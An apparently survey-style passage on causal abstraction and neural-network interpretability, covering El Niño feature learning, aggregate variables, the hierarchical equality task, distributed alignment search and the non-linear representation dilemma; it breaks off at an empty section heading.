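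### El Niño from wind and temperature maps

In normal years, winds from the east push the surface water of the tropical Pacific towards Asia, and cold water rises off South America to replace it. During El Niño this circulation weakens and the eastern Pacific warms. La Niña is the opposite phase. The US weather agency NOAA defines El Niño as a three-month average temperature more than 0.5°C above normal in one region of the ocean. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, tested whether an algorithm given no information about El Niño would find it.

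Their data covered the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014. They had 13,140 pairs of maps, one of the east–west wind and one of the sea surface temperature, each a grid of 9 by 55 values averaged over a week. The algorithm had four steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map of the same week.
2. Put wind maps with similar predictions into the same group. The researchers asked for four groups.
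3. For each temperature map, measure how closely it resembles the temperature maps that occurred with each wind group. Close neighbours mean that such a map is common under that kind of wind.
4. Group the temperature maps that have similar results in step 3, again into four groups.

The first step only approximates the definition, because the network predicts an average temperature map while the definition compares whole probability distributions. It would therefore group together two kinds of wind that produce the same average map but different spreads around it.

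Two of the four temperature groups turned out to be El Niño and La Niña. In the El Niño group, about 75% of the maps were more than 0.5°C above normal in NOAA's region, and about 25% were more than 1.5°C above, which counts as a strong episode. In the La Niña group, about 85% were at least mildly cold and 50% were strongly cold. The El Niño group occurred only when winds in the western Pacific were unusually westerly, and in a quarter of those cases.

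Ordinary clustering, which groups maps that look alike, did not match this precision even with 16 groups. When the researchers shuffled the maps in time, so that winds no longer matched temperatures, El Niño disappeared from the results. This is good evidence that the method identifies El Niño from the relation between wind and sea temperature, not from the shape of the temperature maps alone. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the same number of independent maps would provide, because the weekly averages overlap and El Niño returns only every three to seven years.

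The data don't establish that the groups are causal, because nobody intervened on the wind. The season affects both wind and sea, and the sea also affects the wind by changing the air pressure. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge this feedback and note that the Causal Coarsening Theorem has been proved only for systems without it. Yet they also write that two wind maps in the same group are guaranteed to have the same effect on the temperature groups, which would rule out anything like the mixing of LDL and HDL. That claim is too strong for groups estimated from averages in a system with feedback. They suggest a suitable test, which is to change the wind from one group to another in a detailed climate model and see whether El Niño becomes more likely.

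### What to do with an ambiguous aggregate

Almost no useful aggregate would satisfy the grouping rule if it were taken literally. Chalupka and colleagues accept this, and think that scientists who talk about large-scale variables assume the rule holds approximately. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) makes the more pessimistic claim that, in real life, the effect of changing an aggregate often depends so heavily on how someone changes it that even a weak consistency condition is hard to find.

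The obvious remedy is to refine the variable. Doctors now measure LDL and HDL separately, and a model that includes both can account for the diets' conflicting effects. But this makes the model larger, and the refined variables may also be mixtures.

Another remedy is to restrict the permitted interventions. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, analyzes this remedy for regional averages. Suppose a region has two equally large places, and lowering some quantity by 1 lowers the outcome by 2 in the first place and by 0 in the second. Lowering the quantity by 1 in both places lowers its regional average by 1, and so does lowering it by 2 in either place alone. The average outcome falls by 1 if both places change, by 2 if only the first does, and by 0 if only the second does. Huang proves that if every pattern of change is allowed, setting the average has a definite effect only when all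 the places respond equally. If only uniform shifts are allowed, the effect is always definite and equals the weighted average of the local effects.

The same approach gives total cholesterol a definite effect. If a diet always adds three units of LDL for each unit of HDL, then with the invented coefficients, raising the total by 20 through that diet always adds 2.5 points of risk. But this number also depends on the diet's ratio of LDL to HDL, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a drug that changes only HDL.

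Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, keep the ambiguous variable and change what it means to set it. Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. Two of the plans are cheap, and insurers approve 90% of claims under one of them and only 10% under the other. An analyst who records only "cheap" or "expensive" has merged plans with very different effects. Xia and Bareinboim read "give the customer a cheap plan" as a random draw between the two, in the proportions in which that company normally sells them. The first company sells the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, so the approval rate is

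0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The second company has the opposite mix, and its rate is 0.26.

Merging the cheap plans changes the causal structure of the model. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. After the merge, the company also indicates which cheap plan the customer probably has, so the high-level model needs a direct arrow from company to approval. Xia and Bareinboim give an algorithm that builds such a model from any detailed one. They prove that the two models agree on every question that can be stated in the high-level variables, provided that interventions are read as draws of this kind. In an experiment with images of coloured digits reduced to "light" or "dark", a model without the extra arrow never learned the right answer, however much data it had. With the arrow, the model's errors shrank as the data grew, and they were smaller than those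 of a model that used the full images.

So a lossy variable can support correct causal reasoning and make it easier, but only while the mix stays the same. If the first company stopped selling its good cheap plan, the "effect" of a cheap plan there would fall from 74% to 10%, although no plan had changed. This is a serious weakness if a high-level model needs to remain accurate out of distribution, and an aggregate that passes the strict rule does not have it.

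Often the mix behind an aggregate is stable enough for the aggregate to have a fairly definite effect. A model of a room's temperature, for example, need not account for someone freezing one half and burning the other so that the average stays the same, as a reader commented on a blog post about these definitions. Researchers can also allow any grouping and measure its error, which *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) computes as the largest gap between translating before an intervention and translating after it. The paper also lets a detailed model cover only part of the high-level one, so a study of red and fallow deer can supply the "deer" in a model of a whole forest.

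### Why a fluid does not fit fixed groups

Each aggregate so far combines a fixed set of variables. Total cholesterol always consists of LDL and HDL, and a committee's count always consists of the same three votes. Constructive abstraction, the strictest of Beckers and Halpern's definitions, requires fixed, separate clusters of variables.

Wentworth's blog post *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* gives fluids as a counterexample. A detailed model of a fluid can list the position and momentum of every particle. The usual high-level model divides space into cells and tracks the mass and momentum in each. Particles move between cells, so no fixed division of the particles into clusters gives the mass of a cell over time.

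The trouble disappears if the detailed model records the mass and momentum at each point in space instead of following particles, because a cell is then a fixed cluster of neighbouring points. Both detailed models contain the same information, but only the spatial one has a constructive abstraction to the fluid. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* discusses the general difficulty: whether an action counts as an intervention on a given variable depends on which other variables are in the model. If two particles sit on a line, moving one of them changes one variable in a model of their positions, but both variables in a model of their midpoint and the gap between them.

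Wentworth offered the fluid as a counterexample to a conjecture by Beckers and Halpern that any abstraction which permits all high-level interventions is constructive, apart from technicalities. He withdrew it in the comments because the particle model does not satisfy even their looser definition. A case with ten particles suggests why. To fix the mass of one cell, an experimenter has to place all ten, since any particle left free might be inside it. But placing all ten also fixes the mass of every other cell, so no intervention on the particles corresponds to setting one cell alone. Wentworth concluded that the definition applies more narrowly than he had thought. He proposed another counterexample, in which one low-level variable scrambles the order of the others and the abstraction map needs that variable to restore their order. He also suggested letting the clusters depend on the state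 of the system.

The original condition from Rubenstein and colleagues is loose enough to cover the fluid. It allows any map from low-level to high-level states, including one that depends on each particle's position, and any list of interventions, including a list of only those that place all the particles at once. Whether the fluid meets the condition then depends on whether two arrangements with the same mass and momentum in every cell produce the same flow. For real fluids this holds approximately, for nearly all arrangements. Beckers and Halpern find this condition too permissive and expect the version with fixed clusters to be the most useful in practice.

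## A network that judges whether two pairs match

Someone wiring a neural network by hand can easily arrange its neurons into fixed clusters with one meaning each, but there is no particular reason for a network that learns from examples to develop them. Researchers have studied both kinds of network on the same small task, which makes it a good test of how widely the strict definition applies.

Psychologists call the task hierarchical equality. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs match. They match if each pair contains two identical objects or if each contains two different ones. So A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are both matches, but A, B, C, C is not, because only its second pair contains identical objects.

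The psychologist David Premack introduced a well-known version of this task in 1983 to study whether animals can recognise a relation between relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that chimpanzees succeed with the help of symbols, while other primates and pigeons have not succeeded. They also report that children as young as two succeed, but only if they too have symbols to help them.

Some researchers thought the task required a system that manipulates symbols, and expected neural networks to fail on new objects. The symbolic method they had in mind is a causal model with three rules and four inputs, A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄.

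- B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal, and 0 if they are not.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ are equal, and 0 if they are not.
- C, the answer, is 1 ("match") if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 if they are not.

An XNOR gate checks whether two bits are equal, so when the inputs are 0s and 1s, this model is a circuit of three XNOR gates. Other models also solve the task, such as a table that lists the answer for each of the sixteen possible inputs without comparing two objects.

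### A network built by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give the weights of a network that solves the task for inputs of 0 and 1. It has two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. Every neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero.

The first hidden layer computes x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃. At most one of the first two can be positive, so after ReLU they add up to the size of the difference within pair one, a = |x₁ − x₂|. The other two add up to b = |x₃ − x₄|. The second hidden layer computes a − b, b − a, a and b, and the output neuron combines them into

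output = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

An output of 0 means "match" and anything above 0 means "no match".

| Pair one | Pair two | a | b | Before ReLU | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | match |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no match |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no match |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | match |

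The minus sign in the last step corrects the published weights, which have +0.99 there. That would give 1.98 when both pairs differ, and so the wrong answer. The plus sign must be a misprint, because Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' formula for a larger version of the network subtracts the two terms.

The three-gate model is a constructive abstraction of this network, meaning that each high-level variable has its own separate cluster of low-level variables. Each cluster has a rule that turns its values into a value of the high-level variable. Some low-level variables may belong to no cluster. The clusters and rules determine both the abstraction map and the intervention map.

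This example assigns the first two neurons of the first hidden layer to B₁, the other two to B₂, and the second hidden layer to no high-level variable. B₁ is 1 if its two neurons have equal values, which for real inputs happens only when both are 0. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any such assignment amounts to ignoring some variables, merging others and then merging their values, the same three steps that turned the network for the larger of two numbers into its flag model.

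An interchange intervention shows that the two models agree. The base input is 1, 1, 0, 1. The values in its first pair are the same and those in its second pair differ, so both models output "no match". The source input is 1, 0, 0, 0, where the values in the first pair differ.

In the three-gate model, copying B₁ from the source changes it from 1 to 0. B₂ is already 0, so the answer becomes "match".

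In the network, the first hidden layer is 0, 0, 0, 1 on the base input, and its first two neurons are 1, 0 on the source input. Copying those two values into the base input's hidden layer gives 1, 0, 0, 1. Now a and b are both 1, the output is 0, and the answer is again "match".

The four rows of the table are enough to check every other interchange intervention on this network. The output depends only on a and b, and each of these is 0 or 1 for any input of 0s and 1s. For the larger version, where each object is one of three shapes, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used a computer to check 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources.

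### Values that no input produces

Suppose an experimenter sets the first two neurons to 5 and 5. They are equal, so by the rule above B₁ is 1. If the objects in pair two are also the same, the three-gate model outputs "match". But in the network, a is 10 and b is 0, so the output is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which means "no match".

No input can produce this state, because at least one of the two neurons is always 0. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave the abstraction map undefined for values that no input produces, so the claim does not cover the intervention. Beckers and Halpern's original definition requires a map that covers every value. Lorenz and Tull use "constructive abstraction" for an abstraction that has to hold for any values of the low-level variables, and "interchange abstraction" for one that has to hold only for values that some input produces. By their definitions, the hand-built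 network has only an interchange abstraction.

A better map removes some of the disagreement. If B₁ is 1 only when both neurons are 0, then 5, 5 counts as "different", and the two models agree again. But no map can make them agree at 100, 100. With a = 200, the network's output is 2 if the objects in pair two are the same and 0.01 if they differ, and both values mean "no match". In the three-gate model, changing B₂ always changes the output, whatever the value of B₁.

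It seems reasonable to ignore states that can't occur when the network is used, but which states can occur depends on the inputs. The network accepts any numbers. If its inputs are 200, 0, 1, 0, both pairs differ, so the right answer is "match". But a is 200 and b is 1, so the output is 0.01, which means "no match". The same error occurs whenever both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other. The three-gate model perfectly explains the network for inputs of 0 and 1, but someone who relied on it for arbitrary numbers would sometimes predict the network's output incorrectly.

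### Why single neurons do not line up

Geiger, Harding and Icard do not expect a trained network to look like the one they built. Connectionist researchers, who modelled the mind with neural networks, found in the 1980s that trained networks spread information over many neurons, each of which contributes to several concepts.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with an even smaller network. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether both are 1. The high-level model stores the first input as V₁ and the second as V₂, and answers "yes" if both are 1. The network has two hidden neurons:

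h₁ = cos 20° · x₁ − sin 20° · x₂

h₂ = sin 20° · x₁ + cos 20° · x₂

The hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, hold the two inputs exactly, but as coordinates on axes rotated by 20 degrees. The network answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

Matching V₁ to h₁ fails when the base input is 0, 1 and the source input is 1, 1. In the high-level model, copying V₁ from the source makes both stored values 1, so the answer changes to "yes". In the network, the hidden neurons are −0.34 and 0.94 on the base input, and 0.60 and 1.28 on the source input. Copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network still answers "no".

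The network does store its inputs separately, but along rotated axes. If the experimenter turns the axes back by 20 degrees, the base input has the coordinates 0, 1 and the source input has 1, 1. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives 1, 1. Turning the axes forward again gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "yes". In the rotated coordinates, the two models give the same output under every interchange intervention.

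The network was the same in both tests. The first test failed because the experimenter assumed without evidence that individual neurons were the natural units.

### How DAS finds a rotation

In this example the right angle is known in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, finds a rotation for networks where nobody knows it. The researcher first chooses a layer and decides how many of the rotated coordinates to give each high-level variable. DAS starts from some rotation and repeats these steps:

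1. Pick a base input, a source input and a high-level variable to change, such as B₁. Work out what the high-level model answers when B₁ takes its value from the source.
2. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the layer's activations in each run.
3. In the base run, replace the coordinates assigned to B₁ with those from the source run.
4. Rotate the result back and let the remaining layers compute an answer.
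5. Measure how far this answer is from the high-level model's answer. This number is the loss.
6. Adjust the rotation slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Only the rotation changes, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. Two sources can also supply B₁ and B₂ at the same time. Afterwards the researcher calculates IIA, the share of swaps after which the two models agree.

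DAS replaced a slower approach in which researchers tried one group of neurons after another. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends DAS to Alpaca, a language model, by learning how many coordinates each variable needs.

With the rotation, the explanation has two steps. First, an alignment map re-expresses the network in new coordinates without losing information, and then a constructive abstraction groups those coordinates into high-level variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this combination as a definition of implementation, under which a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some permitted re-expression. Whether a system implements a given algorithm therefore depends on which re-expressions are permitted.

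### What the trained network stores

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on the hierarchical equality task. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the test used objects that had not appeared in training, so memorising the training objects would not have helped. The networks answered every test question correctly. This counts against the prediction that neural networks can't generalise on this task, although the new objects were random lists of the same kind as the old ones.

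To find out how the networks solved the task, the researchers compared three high-level models. One computes both equality relations, like the three-gate model. Another stores only whether the objects in the first pair are equal and leaves the rest to the final step. The last stores only the identity of the first object. All three give the right answer for every input. The table shows the best IIA for each model in the networks' first layer.

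| High-level model | DAS | Nearest groups of single neurons | Search over groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Equality of pair one only | 99% | 60% | 64% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 46% | 50% |

The middle column shows the result for the whole-neuron alignment closest to the rotation that DAS found. The last column comes from a search that tried only blocks of neighbouring neurons, which is presumably why it missed the 73% alignment.

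The model that stores the first object fails because its IIA of about 50% is no better than guessing, although it solves the task as well as the other models. The first two models are compatible, since a network that computes both relations also computes the first one.

The match with both relations holds only in the first layer. The best figure was 67% in the second layer and 53% in the third, probably because the later layers have already combined the two relations, as the second layer of the hand-built network begins to do.

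The IIA also depends on how many coordinates each relation gets. In a layer of 16 neurons, one coordinate per relation produced an IIA of 88%, and eight per relation produced the 100%. With eight each, the two relations take up the whole layer. The perfect score therefore shows that the layer splits cleanly into two parts, one for each pair, but not that each relation is a single direction.

A part of the layer that plays the role of B₁ might store the two objects themselves instead of whether they match, with a later layer comparing them. Swapping both objects would then have the same effect on the answer as swapping the relation, so IIA would be perfect in either case. To test this possibility, Geiger, Wu and colleagues learned a second rotation inside the part assigned to pair one and looked for the identity of the first object. IIA for that identity was 51%, so they concluded that the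 network had encoded the relation itself.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a part of the network that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". But that part split almost perfectly, with an IIA of up to 98%, into one piece for each word, so it stored the two words rather than the relation between them. Without the second rotation, the two networks would have looked equally good, so a perfect IIA doesn't show exactly what a network has computed by that point.

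The scores could be inflated because they are the best of three runs and measure agreement on the same interventions that DAS used to learn the rotation. A rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable angles, so DAS could have fitted the rotation to the examples rather than found structure in the network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues addressed this by running DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the task. DAS could not raise IIA at all when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers. They concluded that DAS can't create new behaviour out of random structure. That conclusion is fair for the trained networks in the table, which had only 16 or 32 neurons per layer, but it is less reassuring for large models. A rotation of a 4,096-neuron layer has more than eight million angles, and the random networks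 show that a large enough layer contains some accidental structure for DAS to exploit.

### Representation and mistakes

If the explanation is right, it is natural to say that part of the first layer represents whether the objects in pair one are the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria for representation, which Harding summarised in an earlier paper. The part must carry information about the property, the rest of the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property.

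Reading a value out of a network tests only the first criterion. An interchange intervention also tests the second, because the network's answer changes only if later layers use what the experimenter swapped.

The possibility of error is harder to account for. Imagine a network that behaves like the three-gate model except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. Whether it misrepresents this pair depends on which high-level model we use. Under the three-gate model it does, but a more complicated model, with the exception built into the rule for B₁, fits the network perfectly and implies no internal mistake. Calling it a mistake means preferring the simpler model even though it is slightly less accurate. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons that might justify this preference, neither of which comes from the abstraction relation itself: the simpler model may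 predict better in general, or the network may be part of a larger system that treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

DAS looks only for rotations. In principle it could use any invertible map that gradient descent can adjust, but Geiger, Wu and colleagues mention that non-linear maps are harder to implement efficiently. The theoretical reason for the restriction is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks store concepts as directions in activation space, or as flat subspaces made up of several directions. If that is true, a rotation can always line up some of the coordinates with the concept. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out an early form of this hypothesis in 1986.

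The hypothesis makes sense because each neuron takes a weighted sum of the layer before it, and a weighted sum is enough to read off the position along a direction. The next layer can therefore use information in this form immediately. Neuroscientists often make the same assumption when they use linear regression to relate brain activity to a computer model.

There is also a lot of supporting evidence. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies, mostly of language models, that used linear methods to locate variables in areas including arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and judgements of truth. They also point out that all of this work assumes the relevant structure is linear if it exists at all. Such studies can therefore show that many variables have a linear form, but they are poorly suited to finding ones that don't.

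The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained some of them to repeat sequences and found what they called onion representations, in which a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, one much larger than the other, so no rotation can put them in separate coordinates.

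Choosing a different variable resolved another apparent counterexample. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on moves from the board game Othello and found that it represented the board in a non-linear way. Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation by looking for whether each piece belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of whether it was black or white. A failed linear search may therefore reflect the researcher's choice of variable more than the network, which is a problem for both sides of the debate.

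Engels and colleagues (2025) found features in language models that need several dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. These features are a problem for the idea that every concept is a single direction, but not for DAS, which can give a variable as many coordinates as it needs. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. They still expect that researchers will need to handle more complex geometries, and cite Karkada and colleagues (2026) and Wurgaft and colleagues (2026). In neuroscience, some critics have argued that linear maps allow too much, and others that they allow too little.

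So the hypothesis is a good working assumption for language models, but it doesn't hold for all neural networks. It also stops explanations from becoming too easy. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that stores two values. D₁ represents whether the objects in pair one are the same. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes in one step from all four inputs and then copies to the output. The circuit never stores whether the objects in pair two are the same.

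But anyone who knows D₁ and D₂ can work that out, because the objects in pair two are the same exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. An alignment map that replaces D₂ with "D₁ equals D₂" therefore turns this circuit into the three-gate model. Under this map, changing B₁ alone requires a strange kind of intervention that rewrites the rule for D₂ as well as the value of D₁. No linear map of the two stored values does the same, so a researcher who permits only rotations will not mistake this circuit for the three-gate model. Unrestricted non-linear maps make the problem much worse, because even untrained networks can then match the algorithm.

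### A counterpart for every rule

Limiting the alignment map makes the test stricter, and so does requiring the two models to match more closely. The consistency condition compares what the models return after an intervention. Lorenz and Tull define a stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction, that also compares the models' rules one by one.

For each high-level variable, some piece of the low-level model must implement that variable's rule. The piece computes the low-level variables that stand for the high-level variable from those that stand for its direct causes. Running the piece and then translating the result into a high-level value must give the same value as translating the causes first and then applying the high-level rule. For B₁, a piece of the network must take in only the first two objects and compute the values of the neurons assigned to B₁.

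Lorenz and Tull prove that for deterministic models, which include ordinary neural networks, a constructive abstraction meets this requirement exactly when its clusters pass a test on the wiring. The test is to trace the connections backwards from the neurons for a high-level variable, stopping at any neuron that belongs to one of its direct causes. The clusters fail if the trace reaches a neuron belonging to some other high-level variable.

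The hand-built network passes. Tracing back from the output leads through the second hidden layer, which belongs to no variable, and stops at the neurons for B₁ and B₂. Tracing back from the neurons for B₁ stops at x₁ and x₂, because the weights from x₃ and x₄ to those neurons are zero. Each gate therefore has its own part of the network, although the match still holds only for values that inputs can produce.

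A trained network will almost never pass. Every neuron in its first layer receives input from all four objects, and after a rotation so does every coordinate. B₁'s coordinates therefore receive input from the third and fourth objects, which don't influence B₁ in the high-level model. The network would pass only if the effects of those two objects on B₁'s coordinates cancelled out exactly. Training doesn't produce exact cancellation, and accuracy doesn't require it, because a small effect can leave every answer unchanged. Such effects are compatible with an IIA of 100%, since IIA depends only on the final answer.

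Lorenz and Tull leave open whether every good abstraction should meet the stricter requirement. The election with two advertisements meets it, as do the other main examples in Beckers and Halpern's paper, but people designed those models by choosing sensible groups of variables. If the requirement excludes nearly every trained fully connected network, it is too strict a standard for explaining them. An approximate version would be more useful because it could measure how much the third and fourth objects affect the coordinates assigned to B₁, and so detect interference between the pairs before it grew large enough to change an answer. Lorenz and Tull name approximate abstraction as a direction for future work.

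## Random networks that can be matched to any algorithm

Philosophers debated how strictly a system has to match an algorithm long before researchers trained rotations to find such matches. In the 1960s, Putnam and others proposed that a physical system runs a program if some mapping pairs its states with the program's states so that the two go through the same steps, but this condition turned out to be far too easy to satisfy.

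A rock in the morning sun keeps warming up, so it is never in the same physical state twice. We can therefore map its states onto those of a program that alternates between two states, A and B. Its state at ten o'clock is A, its state a second later is B, the next is A again, and so on. Under this mapping, the rock runs the program. In 1988 Putnam extended the argument to every program that a machine with finitely many states can run. In 1992 John Searle argued that, by this definition of running a program, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. We would then learn nothing about a brain from the claim that it runs a certain program, because a rock runs the same one.

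The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping has to respect causal structure. The rock's mapping labels only states of the whole rock, and only those that actually occurred. Chalmers required the program's state to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the system. The causal relations among those parts must match the program's rules, even for states the system never enters.

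Causal abstraction similarly requires each high-level variable to have its own part of the system and the two models to agree under interventions. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the problem returns if the alignment map can be any invertible function.

### What the theorem assumes

Their theorem concerns a network and an algorithm that meet five assumptions:

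1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This holds for text and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never discards information about its input.
3. In every layer, and for each possible answer, some pattern of activations makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each high-level variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
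5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

If all five conditions hold, some alignment map makes the network and the algorithm agree under every interchange intervention, including swaps of several variables at once.

The fifth assumption restricts "any algorithm" to algorithms for the task that the network already solves. The theorem is therefore weaker than the claim about the rock, and it does not imply that a network trained to add numbers also plays chess.

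The second assumption also excludes some networks. The hand-built equality network violates it, because the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both produce a first layer of zeros, and no map can recover the first object from those zeros. Networks not designed by hand usually keep more information. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the architecture behind most language models) almost surely meet the assumption when their weights are random. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a trained equality network and never saw the same activations twice.

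### How the proof builds the map

Suppose a network solves the equality task for inputs of 0 and 1, and keeps its sixteen possible inputs distinct. We want to match one of its layers to the three-gate model, which stores whether the objects in the first pair are the same (B₁) and whether those in the second pair are (B₂).

1. Number the inputs from 1 to 16. Re-express the layer so that every new coordinate contains the number of the current input. Input 6 becomes 6, 6, 6 and so on.
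2. Assign the first coordinate to B₁ and the second to B₂, and leave the third unassigned. Anyone can read B₁ from the first coordinate by looking up the input with that number and comparing its first two objects.
3. Consider a swap. Let the base be input 6, which is 0, 1, 0, 1, and the source input 1, which is 0, 0, 0, 0. Copying B₁ from the source gives the coordinates 1, 6, 6.
4. No input produces this mixture, so the map is still free to translate it back into any unused pattern of activations. The three-gate model, with B₁ from input 1 and B₂ from input 6, answers "no match". Choose a pattern that makes the network answer "no match".

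Such a pattern exists by the third assumption, and there are always enough similar patterns to give every mixture its own, so the map stays invertible. In this example, 4,080 of the 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations of numbers are mixtures. The proof handles each mixture this way, extends the map to all other activations, then moves to the next layer.

This construction does not depend on how the network solves the task. Whoever builds the map works out the algorithm's answer for every mixture and writes it into the map, so the network only has to output it. The same network can be matched to a different algorithm by changing the answers written into the map.

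The construction also explains the fifth assumption. Without a swap, the coordinates 6, 6, 6 translate back into the original activations, so the network gives its own answer, and the map can't correct that answer if it is wrong.

### Matches in trained and untrained networks

To test whether such maps can be found in practice, not just proved to exist, Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments on the equality task with three kinds of alignment map. The simplest used groups of single neurons, the next used rotations, and the most flexible used a reversible neural network, whose layers can also be run backwards. They measured IIA on swaps not used for training.

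With rotations, the match with the three-gate model was again much worse by the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stores the two comparisons. The more flexible non-linear map gave close to perfect IIA in every layer, so its results did not show where the comparisons are stored.

The non-linear map also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. The theorem does not cover these networks, because they don't solve the task. But if a network keeps its inputs distinct, a flexible map can compare the objects itself.

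The exception was the model that stores only the identity of the first object, for which IIA stayed at around 50% whichever map the researchers used. When trained on 1.28 million examples, the non-linear map did not exceed 55% even on those examples, but when trained on only 1,000, it reached over 99% on those 1,000. The researchers concluded that a suitable map exists but is too complicated for their reversible network to represent. Inputs that agree on both comparisons end up extremely close together in the trained network, which makes their first objects hard to tell apart.

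In another experiment, the researchers knew which algorithm each network had been trained to implement. Each input is three pairs of objects. A pair matches if its two objects are identical, and the correct output is "yes" if the second pair and at least one of the others match. The two-AND algorithm checks whether pairs one and two both match, checks whether pairs two and three both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The one-AND algorithm checks whether pair two matches, checks whether pair one or pair three matches, and answers "yes" if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer. The researchers trained some networks to store the two-AND algorithm's intermediate values in the second layer, and others to store the one-AND algorithm's. They then tested both algorithms on that layer.

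| The network learned to use | Alignment map | IIA, two-AND | IIA, one-AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-AND | rotation | about 100% | about 75% |
| Two-AND | non-linear | about 100% | nearly as high |
| One-AND | rotation | about 65% | about 100% |
| One-AND | non-linear | 100% | 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear map barely distinguished the two. This is more worrying than the result for untrained networks. Nobody would try to explain a network that can't do its task, but researchers often have to choose between two plausible algorithms for a network that can.

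### Names that the map has not seen

The researchers then turned to language models and a task called indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, such as Mia and Leo, and then says that Leo gave a bag to someone. The language model has to continue with "Mia". The high-level model has one middle variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name.

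They tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from different points in training. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But the non-linear map reached near-perfect IIA on all four sizes before training, and training made the match worse for the two smaller models.

A model can fail a task and still match an algorithm for it perfectly, because IIA is calculated only from answers given after a swap. The swap lets the map change the activations and so steer the model towards the right name. Researchers can detect this problem by also checking the model's answers without a swap, so they should always report IIA alongside ordinary accuracy.

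The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every point in training, including the start. Maps with one or two layers succeeded only later, and the rotation came close to a perfect match only at the end of training. The simplest map that worked therefore depended on what the model had learned.

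The test sentences in these experiments were new, but the names in them had also appeared in the map's training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still matched perfectly and the rotation matched fairly well.

This is the most encouraging result in the paper for anyone who wants to use causal abstraction. The match with the untrained model seems to have depended on particular names, while the match with the trained model carried over to new names. But the evidence comes from one task and one size of model, and testing on new inputs does not always reveal a spurious match. In the equality task, every test object was a new list of random numbers, and untrained networks still scored above 80%. The test inputs probably have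 to differ from the training inputs in a way that is relevant to the algorithm.

### The dilemma

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss structure that a network uses, such as the onion representations in small recurrent networks. If they allow any invertible map, they will find the structure they are looking for whether or not the network uses it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

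They lean towards linear maps for the Pythia models because the rotation's IIA followed the model's own progress most closely. They admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument, and that the rotation's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that linear maps can also produce spurious matches.

### Implementation without explanation

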